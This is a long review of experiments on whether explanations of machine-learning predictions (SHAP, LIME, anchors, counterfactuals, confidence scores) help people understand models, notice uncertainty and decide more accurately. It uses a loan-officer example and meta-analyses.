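The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system made its prediction. LIME and the combined display received the highest ratings for both kinds of data, although LIME hardly helped with reviews and the combined display did not significantly help with anything. On the changed-case test, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a difference in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income records. Hase and Bansal found no evidence of a link between ratings and understanding, though a weak one is still possible.

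One of their reviews shows how a correct explanation can fail to help. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", the prediction became negative. The anchor for the original review was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review did not contain that word, so the anchor did not apply to it and could not help the students. LIME listed five words, all with tiny weights, which suggested that changing them would not matter. After the students saw the explanations, 7 of 13 answers were correct, about what guessing would produce.

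The loan applicant's anchor, "at least 3 missed payments and at most 2 years in the job", has the same gap. For an applicant with 2 missed payments and 2 years in the job, the model predicts default if they have high debt and repayment otherwise. The officer can't work out either prediction from the rule.

### Seeing the whole model

People may fail these tests because the explanation misdescribed the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ruled this out in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; conference version 2021) by showing people the model itself. In four preregistered experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood.

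The model was a linear regression that added $350,000 to an apartment's predicted price for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. One version used only these two features, and the other used six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. In the first experiment, some of the 1,250 participants could see the figures for each feature, and others saw only the model's prediction. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed its prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves.

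Showing people a model helped them predict it only when it was very simple. People who could see the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. Those who could see all eight figures guessed least accurately, even compared with people who saw no figures.

Better understanding did not lead to better use of the model. People who saw the two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions.

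The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was used to test whether people could spot a flaw in the model. The model priced it far too high because it added the full amount for every bathroom. People who saw the two-feature model could tell that it ignored bedrooms. Yet people who could see the model's figures corrected the price less than those who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 750 people judged the apartments at typical American prices.

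In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the price of every apartment before they knew there would be a model. This time, seeing the model's figures made no significant difference to how much they corrected its mistakes. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, went back to showing the model first. Once again, seeing the figures made people correct the mistakes less, unless a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

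Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the figures distracted people from the apartment itself. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a warning that almost gives away the mistake could help people regardless of why they missed it. The fourth experiment also used only the two-feature model, which has few figures to distract anyone. Alternatively, seeing the calculation may make an absurd price look justified.

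In a small pilot study, people who saw the two-feature model gave first estimates for apartments that were closer to the model's predictions, which they had not yet seen. They had probably started to use the model's figures themselves. A loan officer who understands a model well may gradually come to use the same criteria, and would then be less likely to disagree when the model is wrong.

### Rules, bar charts and sentences

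Most post-hoc explanations show only a small part of the model, and their format varies with the method. Feature contributions usually appear as bar charts, while rules and counterfactuals usually appear as sentences. If people understand the bar charts better, the reason could be either the method or the format.

A 2025 study in the Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction separated the effect of the explanation method from that of its format by presenting explanations from LIME, anchors and a counterfactual search both as charts and as text. One neural network predicted the risk that a defendant would reoffend, and another predicted a person's weight category from their habits. A control group saw only the predictions.

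After each explanation, participants picked the features they thought had influenced the prediction most. The researchers scored these choices for precision and recall. Suppose an explanation of the loan prediction lists missed payments and years in job, and the officer picks missed payments and high debt. One of the officer's two choices is on the list, so precision is 50 per cent. The officer found one of the two listed features, so recall is also 50 per cent.

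Rules conveyed the important features best. People who saw counterfactuals understood the model about as well as the control group. The format mattered more for trust, and people found charts more trustworthy than text. A bank that chose displays by how much its officers trusted them could therefore pick a chart that helps them understand the model less than a plain sentence would.

However, the scoring favors rules because they state the important features outright, while a counterfactual mentions only the features it changes. In the insulin experiment, rules also helped people name the decisive factor but did not significantly help them predict the advice, so the evidence that rules help people name features is stronger than the evidence that they help people predict the model's output.

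### Conversations and the illusion of understanding

People who don't understand one explanation could ask for another. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether a conversation helps them do so. The 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a prediction that was right for seven of them. One group saw only the predictions. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out changes to the application. Two groups got the same explanations through a scripted chat, which for one of the groups also referred to the features participants had named as important. The last group could ask a GPT-4 chatbot questions in their own words.

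The paper's abstract reports that conversation improved understanding, but its statistical test found no significant advantage over the dashboard. The chatbot group scored significantly worse than the other groups with explanations on the objective measure of understanding. Participants spent an average of 62 minutes with the chatbot, compared with 34 for the dashboard and 22 for predictions alone.

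Every group that saw explanations followed the model more than the group that saw only predictions, including when the model was wrong. When participants' first answer was right and the model's advice was wrong, those who saw only predictions kept their answer 57 per cent of the time. The figure was 29 per cent with the dashboard, 23 per cent with the basic scripted chat and 11 per cent with the chatbot. Final accuracy was between 62 and 67 per cent in every group, with no significant differences.

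He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. A fluent answer to every question could easily create this impression. The illusion would also explain why people in the study who felt that the explanations had improved their understanding of the features were no more accurate, but gave up more right answers for wrong advice (a correlation of −0.29 with RSR).

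But the experiment did not measure the illusion itself. A researcher could do that by asking people to rate their understanding, explain step by step how the model decides, and then rate their understanding again. If the rating fell sharply, the first one was probably inflated. Without such a test, the result could have other causes. For example, participants may have known that they didn't understand the model but followed it because a system with so many explanations looked competent.

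The objective measure also has a weakness, because it may partly measure how closely people's own judgement matches the model's rather than how well they understand it. Participants named the three features that had most influenced their own decision, and He and colleagues compared these with the model's SHAP ranking. An officer who knows what the model relies on, but considers it wrong, would get a low score. People with higher scores were more accurate (a correlation of 0.33), but they also agreed with the model more (0.47) and gave up more right answers (−0.30 with RSR).

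### From one applicant to the whole model

An explanation of a single prediction may teach people little about other predictions. SHAP gives the loan applicant's 3 missed payments a contribution of +1.6, but from this alone the officer can't tell what 1 or 5 missed payments would contribute.

A second case can help a great deal. Suppose the next applicant has missed 5 payments, spent 6 years in the job and has high debt. These contribute +3.2, −1.0 and +0.6. Compared with the first case, two more missed payments add 1.6, or 0.8 each, and four more years in the job subtract 2.0, or 0.5 each. High debt raises the debt contribution from −0.4 to +0.6, a difference of 1.0. Together with the average output of −1.8, the two explanations give the officer enough information to reconstruct the whole formula.

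This works only because the formula is a simple sum and the officer knows that it is. The earlier model added 1.2 only for applicants with both many missed payments and a short time in the job, so each feature gets a contribution of 0.6 for those applicants. An officer who has seen only such applicants would expect missed payments to contribute 0.6 for someone with many missed payments and a long time in the job, when the true contribution is zero. To discover this, the officer needs to see cases in which the two features vary separately, and a given day's applicants may not include any.

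People also have to remember what they have learned. Some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to retain lessons from the 16 explained examples, which they could not look at again during the test. This may be why prototypes helped with changed cases, where the explanation stayed on the screen, but not with new ones. Hase and Bansal also chose not to use existing methods for picking a set of examples that covers as much of the model's behaviour as possible, and they accept that LIME and anchors might have done better with such a set. But even without explanations, the students predicted about 70 per cent of new cases correctly, so they had probably learned a good deal from the examples alone.

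A global summary saves people from piecing together how the model works. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows the direction of a feature's effect, which permutation importance leaves out. To draw one for years in job, a program sets every past applicant's time in the job to 1 year, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for 2 years, 3 years and so on. For the loan model, the average log-odds fall by 0.5 with each year. The interfaces in the study by He and colleagues offered these plots. Participants in the basic scripted chat group opened them 13.5 times on average, compared with 3.6 times in the chatbot group. This could be one reason for the chatbot group's low score, although the experiment did not test it.

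Averages can also hide important effects from an officer. If a model treats a long time in the job as a good sign for employees and an equally bad sign for the self-employed, and the bank has equal numbers of each, the plot could be flat. The officer would conclude that time in the job doesn't matter, when it matters for every applicant. Separate plots for the two groups would solve this, but each added plot makes the summary longer. The apartment experiments suggest that summaries soon become too long to follow, since people there struggled with a complete and exact summary of only eight figures.

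## Can people tell from an explanation that the model is unsure?

An officer who had reconstructed the loan formula could calculate that the model gives the current applicant only a 60 per cent chance of default. Most officers have only a display, so they can notice this uncertainty only if the display shows it in a form they recognise.

### Signs of doubt in each kind of display

SHAP's contributions contain all the information needed to see that the model is unsure, but the officer has to add up every bar and include the average output. For the current applicant, the total is log-odds of 0.4, close to the 0 at which the model would switch to predicting repayment. Someone who looks only at the features sees two long bars for default, +1.6 and +1.0, and one short bar against it, −0.4. These add up to 2.2, which, read as log-odds, would mean a 90 per cent probability of default instead of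 60.

People can just as easily think the model is unsure when it is confident. Suppose another applicant has missed 1 payment, spent 4 years in the job and does not have high debt. The first two contributions are zero because both values are average, and the third is −0.4. The display is almost empty, yet the log-odds are −2.2 and the model gives a 90 per cent probability of repayment. Long bars show that an applicant is unusual, which has little to do with how sure the model is.

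Long bars in LIME can even be a sign that the model is unsure. Another missed payment raises the current applicant's probability of default by about 19 percentage points. It adds less than 2 points for someone with 6 missed payments who has just started their job and whose probability of default is already 98 per cent. An officer who took long bars for confidence would wrongly conclude that the model is more certain about the current applicant.

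Nearest neighbours indicate doubt when their outcomes are mixed, such as three defaults in five. This is easy to read, but with only five neighbours, a doubtful case can easily show four or five defaults by chance and look clear-cut. Some displays list the model's predictions for the neighbours instead of their outcomes. Mixed predictions mean that the applicant is close to the model's dividing line, but not that the model is often wrong there.

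A counterfactual indicates that a prediction is uncertain when a very small change would flip it, as one more year in the job does here. This works only if the officer knows that a year is a small difference among applicants and the model's output changes gradually. Suppose a model gives a 95 per cent probability of default below 3 years in the job and 5 per cent from 3 years on. For an applicant one week short of 3 years, one more week would flip the prediction even though it was nearly certain.

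The anchor "at least 3 missed payments and at most 2 years in the job" doesn't show whether the model is unsure, because it covers both the current applicant, at 60 per cent, and the one at 98 per cent. Feature importance is the same for every applicant, so it can't show which predictions are doubtful.

### A confidence score against SHAP bars

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether people can tell from SHAP bars that a model is unsure, and whether showing its confidence as a number works better. Online workers guessed whether a person in the 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. Beside each fact, they saw how many out of ten people with that characteristic earned that much, which gave them some of the information the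 model had.

Participants practised on 20 cases with feedback and then judged 40 more. They gave their own answer, saw the information from the model, and then chose between their answer and the model's. A right answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2. Zhang and colleagues chose eight cases from each of five bands of model confidence, from 50–60 per cent up to 90–100 per cent, so participants saw many more low-confidence predictions than they would have in a random sample.

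The first experiment tested the confidence score with 72 people in eight groups of nine. Half the groups saw the score, stated as how many times out of 10 the model was correct on similar individuals. Half the groups saw the model's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without knowing it.

Without the confidence score, people chose the model's answer about equally often in all five confidence bands (p = 0.126 for a difference between bands). Even with the facts of the case and 20 rounds of practice, they apparently could not tell when the model was unsure. With the score, they chose its answer much more often when confidence was above 80 per cent, but their choices varied little below that (p < 0.001 for the change in pattern). The effect was similar for people who had to hand cases over to the model without seeing its answer.

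In the second experiment, nine new people saw SHAP bars instead of the score. The bars included one for the baseline, so the display had all the information needed to detect a doubtful prediction. Zhang and colleagues compared these people with two groups from the first experiment, one that saw only the prediction and one that also saw the score. People who saw the bars chose the model's answer about equally often in every band. They did not differ significantly from those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.66), and they switched significantly less often than those who saw the score (p < 0.001).

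Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in machine learning don't think of adding up the bars. They may instead check whether the longest ones make sense. In two examples in the paper where the model was unsure, the main reason for predicting a high income is marital status. That reason is sensible, but it would often also be near the top when the model was sure. The bars may also have been too much to take in, or some participants may have ignored them.

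Nine people are too few to rule out a useful effect, and Wang and Yin found that feature contributions made people aware of uncertainty when they judged whether someone would reoffend. The nine also joined separately, so people were not randomly assigned to see the bars or the score. Still, the direct comparison between the bars and the score is better evidence than the lack of a difference between the bars and the prediction alone. It suggests that any effect of the bars was much smaller than the effect of the score.

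Other explanations may make a model's uncertainty easier to notice. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Dodge and colleagues, in which people found an explanation more alarming when it named the few features that could flip the prediction than when it listed every feature's contribution. However, the participants were judging whether the model was unfair, not whether it was unsure.

### Better calibrated, but no more accurate

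The confidence score made people rely on the model more when it was more certain, but their final answers were no more accurate. This was because, without help, they were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, including the lowest. On average, they were right 65 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent.

Suppose the model is right on 60 of 100 doubtful applications and the officer is right on 55. The model is then right in five more of their disagreements than the officer. Unless the officer has some other way to tell these applications apart, the officer does best to follow the model on all of them, even though it is unsure. A low score is a reason to overrule the model only if the person overruling it is more accurate than it on those cases.

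There was also little room for improvement when the model's confidence score was high. Participants already agreed with the model on most of these cases, so they had few wrong answers to correct.

Zhang and colleagues think that confidence scores could improve decisions if people had information the model lacked. They tried to create this situation by training a second model without marital status and telling half the participants in the first experiment that they had this extra fact. Telling them made no significant difference to how often they chose the model's answer. But the extra fact gave people hardly any advantage, since the second model was right on 83 per cent of ordinary test cases, compared with 84 per cent for the full model. A loan officer who has interviewed the applicant may have a much larger advantage.

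### Explanations next to a confidence score

In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues tested showing people both a model's confidence and an explanation. The 184 participants, who had little or no trading experience, each made four decisions to buy or sell a share. These depended on whether its price would rise or fall over the next week, which is hard for people and models alike to predict. Participants always saw a price chart, the AI's prediction and its confidence. One decision came with no explanation, one with three similar past situations, one with SHAP values shown as coloured cells, and one with a rule.

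Participants ranked what had helped them most. They put the explanation last whether confidence was high or low. They ranked the chart and the AI's prediction about equally when confidence was high, but put the chart first when it was low. People therefore seem to have noticed the confidence score and turned to the underlying data when it was low.

Their decisions were much less impressive, given that guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. When the model's confidence was high, people were right 52.5 per cent of the time with SHAP, 50.5 per cent with rules and 43 per cent with similar situations. When it was low, they did best with no explanation, at 52.4 per cent.

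The table shows the percentage of decisions in which people followed the AI. The figures are calculated from the regression coefficients and the few percentages that Cau and colleagues report. Each figure is based on about 46 decisions, so it could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

| Explanation | Low confidence, AI right | Low confidence, AI wrong | High confidence, AI right | High confidence, AI wrong |
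|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 37 | 39 | 63 |
| Similar situations | 46 | 48 | 39 | 53 |
| SHAP | 33 | 52 | 46 | 41 |
| Rules | 39 | 55 | 55 | 54 |

Cau and colleagues conclude that SHAP and rules suit a confident AI, because people then agreed with its right predictions more often. But with rules, people agreed with its wrong predictions just as often, and with SHAP the two rates differed by only 5 points. When confidence was low, people who saw SHAP or rules followed wrong advice more often than right advice, so Cau and colleagues recommend hiding explanations of low-confidence predictions. The evidence for this is thin, because at low confidence neither SHAP (p = 0.068) nor rules (p = 0.135) made people significantly less accurate than no explanation did. The recommendation is still plausible, since a persuasive explanation can make a guess look better founded than it is.

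Cau and colleagues also chose the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong at each level of confidence, so the confidence score could not help participants tell which predictions were right. It was still sensible for participants to trust the confident predictions more.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* is a follow-up study on loan applications by two of the same researchers. The 288 participants, most with no experience of approving loans, practised on eight applications and then judged eight more. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, confidence and general accuracy. Each of the other four groups also saw one kind of explanation: similar applications, SHAP values, an anchor or three DiCE counterfactuals.

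With loans, the odds that people agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high, and people found those cases easier. Explanations did not significantly change the effect of confidence on agreement, accuracy or perceived difficulty. This differs from the result with stocks, where SHAP and rules helped only when the AI was confident.

Participants didn't decide on their own before seeing the AI's answer, so they might have made the same decisions on the high-confidence applications without it. The confidence score was also misleading, since the AI was right on two of the four high-confidence applications and three of the four low-confidence ones.

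Counterfactuals gave the most promising result, though only in an exploratory analysis. Going by the published coefficients, people who saw them were more accurate than the group without AI, and almost all of that gain came from applications where the AI was wrong. There were only three of these, and attributing the gain to the counterfactuals would require a comparison with the group that saw only the prediction. Participants also found counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than SHAP charts.

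### What can go wrong with the score itself

The model's confidence may not match how often it is right. Suppose the bank's model gives a group of applicants an 80 per cent chance of default, but only 60 per cent of them default. Zhang and colleagues mention two standard corrections, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Both compare the model's scores with the outcomes of cases it was not trained on. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to this data, and isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps. After either correction, the officer would see about 60 per cent instead of 80. The bank can make the comparison only for loans it granted.

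Such corrections don't always work. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, the methods the researchers tried did not significantly improve the loan model's calibration. A confidence score can also be accurate on average but wrong for each group of people. If predictions at 80 per cent confidence are right 95 per cent of the time for employees and 65 per cent for the self-employed, and the groups are the same size, the predictions are right 80 per cent of the time overall.

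People can misread even an accurate score. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs as a number of times out of 10 because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. The scores in the stock and loan experiments were easier to misread. The researchers calculated them with separate measures of uncertainty and put them on a scale from 0 to 100. Some were as low as 12 per cent for stocks and 9 per cent for loans, although a model that picks the likelier of two answers must give it a probability of at least 50 per cent. Someone who took "12 per cent confident" literally would conclude that the AI was very likely wrong and choose the other answer.

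People may also mistakenly treat a model's confidence in one prediction as evidence about the whole model. The loan paper cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin on predicting speed-dating outcomes, in which people believed the model was more accurate when its confidence was higher.

### Cases unlike the training data

Suppose a loan applicant has missed 12 payments, spent 20 years in the same job and does not have high debt. The loan formula gives log-odds of default of −1.4, which means an 80 per cent chance of repayment. But the bank may never have lent to anyone like this, in which case the formula is extending a linear pattern beyond the data it was fitted to.

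Researchers call this kind of uncertainty epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. More data would reduce it but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcomes themselves, as when two identical borrowers fare differently. An ordinary confidence score mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. Nearest neighbours can reveal epistemic uncertainty, because the closest past applicants would look nothing like this one. MACEst, the program that produced the confidence scores in the stock experiment, also uses nearest neighbours to estimate how far a prediction can be trusted.

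Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested how people cope with cases unlike those the model was trained on. One task was to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and another was to predict whether they would reoffend within two years. For both tasks, Liu and colleagues trained the models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, then tested them on younger ones as well. In the third task, the model learned to recognise professions from biographies of at least 281 characters and was also tested on shorter ones. The table gives the percentage of right answers when people and models worked separately.

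| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Professions | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups, and each person judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The groups differed in the help they had during training and the test. Static help showed the model's prediction and coloured the features that counted for or against it. The models were linear, so the explanations used their own coefficients instead of a post-hoc method, but they looked much like feature contributions.

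When judging defendants awaiting trial, people agreed with the model about 10 percentage points less often on the unfamiliar cases, and they also agreed less with its wrong predictions there. The same differences appeared in the group that never saw a prediction or an explanation and whose own judgments just matched the model's output less often, so the drop in agreement doesn't show that people noticed the model's uncertainty. With biographies, people agreed slightly more with the model on unfamiliar cases, although it was less accurate on them.

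People did worse than the model alone on familiar cases, whatever kind of help they had. They roughly equalled the model on unfamiliar defendants, mainly because it did so much worse on them. No group significantly outperformed the model in any task.

Liu and colleagues also built interactive explanations that let people change a defendant's age or record, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. People were no more accurate with these than with static explanations, even though seeing how small a change flips the prediction should make the model's uncertainty easier to notice. In the release task, people who had interactive help during the test agreed with the model most often. In both defendant tasks, they were also more likely to say that the help was useful.

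Interviews with 15 students suggest one reason. Some hardly used the controls, while others experimented with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." In the larger experiments, people who had used interactive explanations were more likely to name some personal characteristics as important to their decisions, such as age in the release task and race and sex in the reoffending task. Liu and colleagues fear that interaction may magnify people's biases. They suggest that future displays show how similar a case is to the training data and offer counterfactuals automatically, so people don't have to find them by trial and error.

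### Putting the uncertainty into the explanation

Some newer methods attach a margin of error to the explanation. Depending on the method, the margin may describe uncertainty about the prediction or uncertainty about the explanation, which are separate. For example, SHAP can divide the current applicant's 60 per cent exactly among the applicant's details, but the outcome is still as uncertain as before. LIME can give a different explanation each time it runs, even when the prediction is at 98 per cent.

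People may confuse an anchor's precision with the certainty of the prediction. Participants in the loan experiment who saw an anchor also saw its precision, which is how reliably the rule reproduces the model's prediction. The anchor for the current applicant has a precision of 100 per cent because the model predicts default for everyone who fits the rule. A loan officer could easily take this to mean that default is certain.

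BayesLIME measures uncertainty about the explanation. For each slope in LIME's surrogate, it uses the artificial cases to calculate a range of plausible values. With 100 artificial applicants, the effect of another year in the job might be −12 percentage points, with a range from −20 to −4. With 10,000, the range would narrow to about −12.8 to −11.2, while the model's probability of default stayed at 60 per cent. A narrow range shows that the program would find nearly the same slope again, but not that a straight line describes the model well. BayesLIME therefore also estimates how far the model's predictions scatter around the line.

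Calibrated Explanations covers the prediction as well. It uses a set of past cases with known outcomes to correct the model's probability, and does so twice for each new applicant. The program adds the applicant to the set as someone who repaid, fits a staircase by isotonic regression, and reads off a probability *p*₀. It then repeats the calculation as if the applicant had defaulted, which gives *p*₁. If the results are 0.55 and 0.63, a single estimate is

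p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁) = 0.63 / 1.08 ≈ 0.58

The estimate of 58 per cent reflects uncertainty about whether this person will default. The range from 55 to 63 shows how precisely the past cases determine that estimate, and it would be wider if few past cases had similar scores. The program explains the prediction by changing one feature at a time and recalculating the probability, so each feature's effect has a range too.

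An officer would then have to interpret a probability and its range, plus an effect and its range for every feature. People in Zhang and colleagues' experiment made little use of a much simpler chart. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) class Bayesian local explanations, which include BayesLIME, as unsuitable for non-experts, although this is their own assessment and not a result from users.

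Newen and colleagues used a visual method called Unsupervised DeepView in their own experiment. It maps a whole dataset, with light areas marking uncertain cases, and shows individual examples beside the map. The 196 participants imagined choosing an AI system to read handwritten digits for a company. All of them rated two systems described by accuracy figures, and 100 also rated two systems with maps. One of the systems with maps marked badly written digits as uncertain, and the other marked clearly written ones. Both had the same stated accuracy, so anyone who put more trust in the first system, whose uncertainty made sense, must have used something in the display.

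The examples may not have caused this. The maps also differed in how many images were uncertain, and viewers could have preferred the darker one. The task is also easier than a loan officer's, because anyone can see whether a digit is badly written, while few people could tell from a row of figures whether a model is right to be unsure. DeepView also marks an image as uncertain both when the model is unsure of its answer and when someone may have manipulated the image to cause a wrong answer. A bank would want its officers to spend more time on the file in the first case and check for fraud in the second.

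## How much do explanations add to a prediction shown alone?

In a meta-analysis by Haag, people who saw a model's prediction with an explanation were much more accurate than people who had no help, but only slightly more accurate than people who saw the prediction alone. Most single experiments are too small to detect a modest benefit, so Haag combined 33 experiments from 27 articles, giving more weight to more precise results. Every decision in these experiments was either right or wrong. The comparison with the prediction alone is the relevant one for a bank that already shows its officers the prediction and has to decide whether an explanation is worth the time it takes to read.

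### About one more right answer in a hundred

Haag reports standardised gains. A standardised gain is the difference in average accuracy between two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ from one another. Every row of the table after the first compares people who saw an explanation with people who saw only the AI's output.

| Experiments included | Standardised gain | 95% interval |
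|---|---|---|
| Compared with no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Compared with AI only, all experiments | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature contributions or importance | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals or anchors | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

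In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so a gain of 0.52 standard deviations is nearly 6 points and a gain of 0.09 is about 1 point. An officer who judged a hundred applications would therefore get about one more right with explanations than with the prediction alone. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person who saw only the prediction about 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if explanations had no benefit.

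The conversion is rough because the standard deviation depends partly on how many cases each participant judges. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time in the long run can easily score 60 or 80 per cent on 16 cases but will usually score closer to 70 on 50 cases. Scores therefore vary more by chance in short experiments, and the same gain in percentage points becomes a smaller standardised effect.

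A gain of 0.09 is also too small for most experiments to detect. A researcher would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If an experiment with 50 people per group finds "no significant difference", the true effect could still be the average benefit in the meta-analysis, no benefit or some harm.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment with a checklist that medical researchers use for randomised trials, which covers, for example, how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded any afterwards. Seventeen experiments had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Gains were larger in experiments with a higher risk of bias. Among the low-risk experiments, the gain was 0.05 and not significant (p = 0.38). Even this rating was fairly lenient, since an experiment could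 count as low-risk without a published analysis plan. The figures for the experiments that raised some concerns are contradictory, because the gain of 0.11 has a p-value of 0.02 but an interval from −0.04 to 0.25, which includes zero.

Only feature contributions and importance produced a significant gain, but the differences between the three types of explanation were not significant (p = 0.49), so this result doesn't show that feature contributions and importance work better than examples or counterfactuals. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough that either could help more than feature contributions or do harm. Haag also grouped anchors with counterfactuals, so the figure of −0.02 is not an estimate for counterfactuals alone.

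The AI-only condition also varied across experiments. Some showed only a prediction, while others added the model's confidence. An explanation has less to add if people can already see the model's confidence.

Finally, the meta-analysis measures accuracy, not calibration, as Haag acknowledges. Officers could gain one point because they got slightly better at spotting the model's mistakes, or because they followed a good model more often without considering the case, as the officers with explanations did in the example of the hundred loans.

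### The same answer from nine articles

Haag's estimate is similar to that of a much smaller earlier meta-analysis, but more precise. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered nine articles and found a gain of 0.59 over no help and 0.07 over the AI's prediction alone. The second figure comes from 11 comparisons with 999 observations and was not significant (interval −0.15 to 0.30).

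Schemmer and colleagues also calculated that the result of a new experiment might fall anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, or from considerable harm to considerable benefit. A bank that adds explanations to its own screen can therefore infer little about its own case from the small average. In Haag's data, most of the variation came from five unusual results. Without them, the average gain was 0.10 and the remaining results were largely consistent.

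The details of the 2022 analysis deserve some caution. Two of its 11 comparisons, with a fifth of the total weight, tested confidence scores, which Schemmer and colleagues counted as explanations. Its most extreme figures also conflict with the original articles. For the insulin experiment, it reports a gain of 1.36 from examples, with an interval well above zero, but van der Waa and colleagues found no significant improvement in correct decisions. For a reoffending task, it reports a loss of 0.55 from anchors, with an interval well below zero, but the original article found no significant difference between the groups (all p-values above 0.75). The meta-analysis may therefore have used inaccurate averages or standard deviations. Haag's newer analysis reused some of these statistics where an article lacked its own, but removing any single result from it leaves the gain between 0.08 and 0.10.

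Schemmer and colleagues found that people with an AI and explanations outperformed people working alone by 0.72 on texts but only 0.01 on tables, the format of a loan file. This is weak evidence about the effect of explanations, because the comparison group had no AI. Six of the eight results on tables also came from Liu and colleagues' experiments on predictions about defendants, in which the model was only 5 to 8 points more accurate than people and so could improve their predictions only a little.

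### When the AI is no better than the person

Many experiments can't show whether explanations improve people's judgement, because the AI is far more accurate than the participants. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment on fake hotel reviews. People were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI and explanations, but the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. Anything that made people copy the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

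Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two, participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84 per cent of the time. In the third, they answered 20 law-school admission questions, on which the AI was right 65 per cent of the time. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right. Those judging reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90 per cent right, which was more than they could get by copying the AI.

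Every group that had help from an AI saw the AI's confidence, and most also saw an explanation. For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that most influenced the AI, but in some groups a person chose the highlights instead. For the admission questions, a person wrote a short argument for the AI's answer. About 100 people completed each version.

Seeing the AI's prediction and confidence made people more accurate, but adding an explanation did not measurably improve their accuracy further. On beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone, 89 per cent with the AI's prediction and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw the words supporting its prediction (p = 0.24 for the difference between the last two). Even without explanations, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The pattern was the same on the other two tasks.

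For beer reviews and admission questions, the totals were similar because explanations had two opposite effects. People accepted the AI's answer more often whether it was right or wrong, so they became more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When an AI is right 84 per cent of the time, a gain of 2 points on its right answers is enough to cancel a loss of 10 points on its wrong ones.

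Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation did about 5 points better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned from the feedback to trust it less. In their survey, participants who judged book reviews were the most likely to report ignoring the AI.

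To prevent over-reliance, Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations that highlighted the words both for and against the AI's prediction when its confidence was below about 89 per cent. People then agreed with the AI less often on these doubtful cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve. This may be because most of the doubtful predictions were right. In each review task, 25 of the 50 predictions fell below the threshold, and 18 of those were correct. Someone who is suspicious of all doubtful predictions will reject many correct ones, and even someone who rejects only the wrong ones has to find the right answer to benefit.

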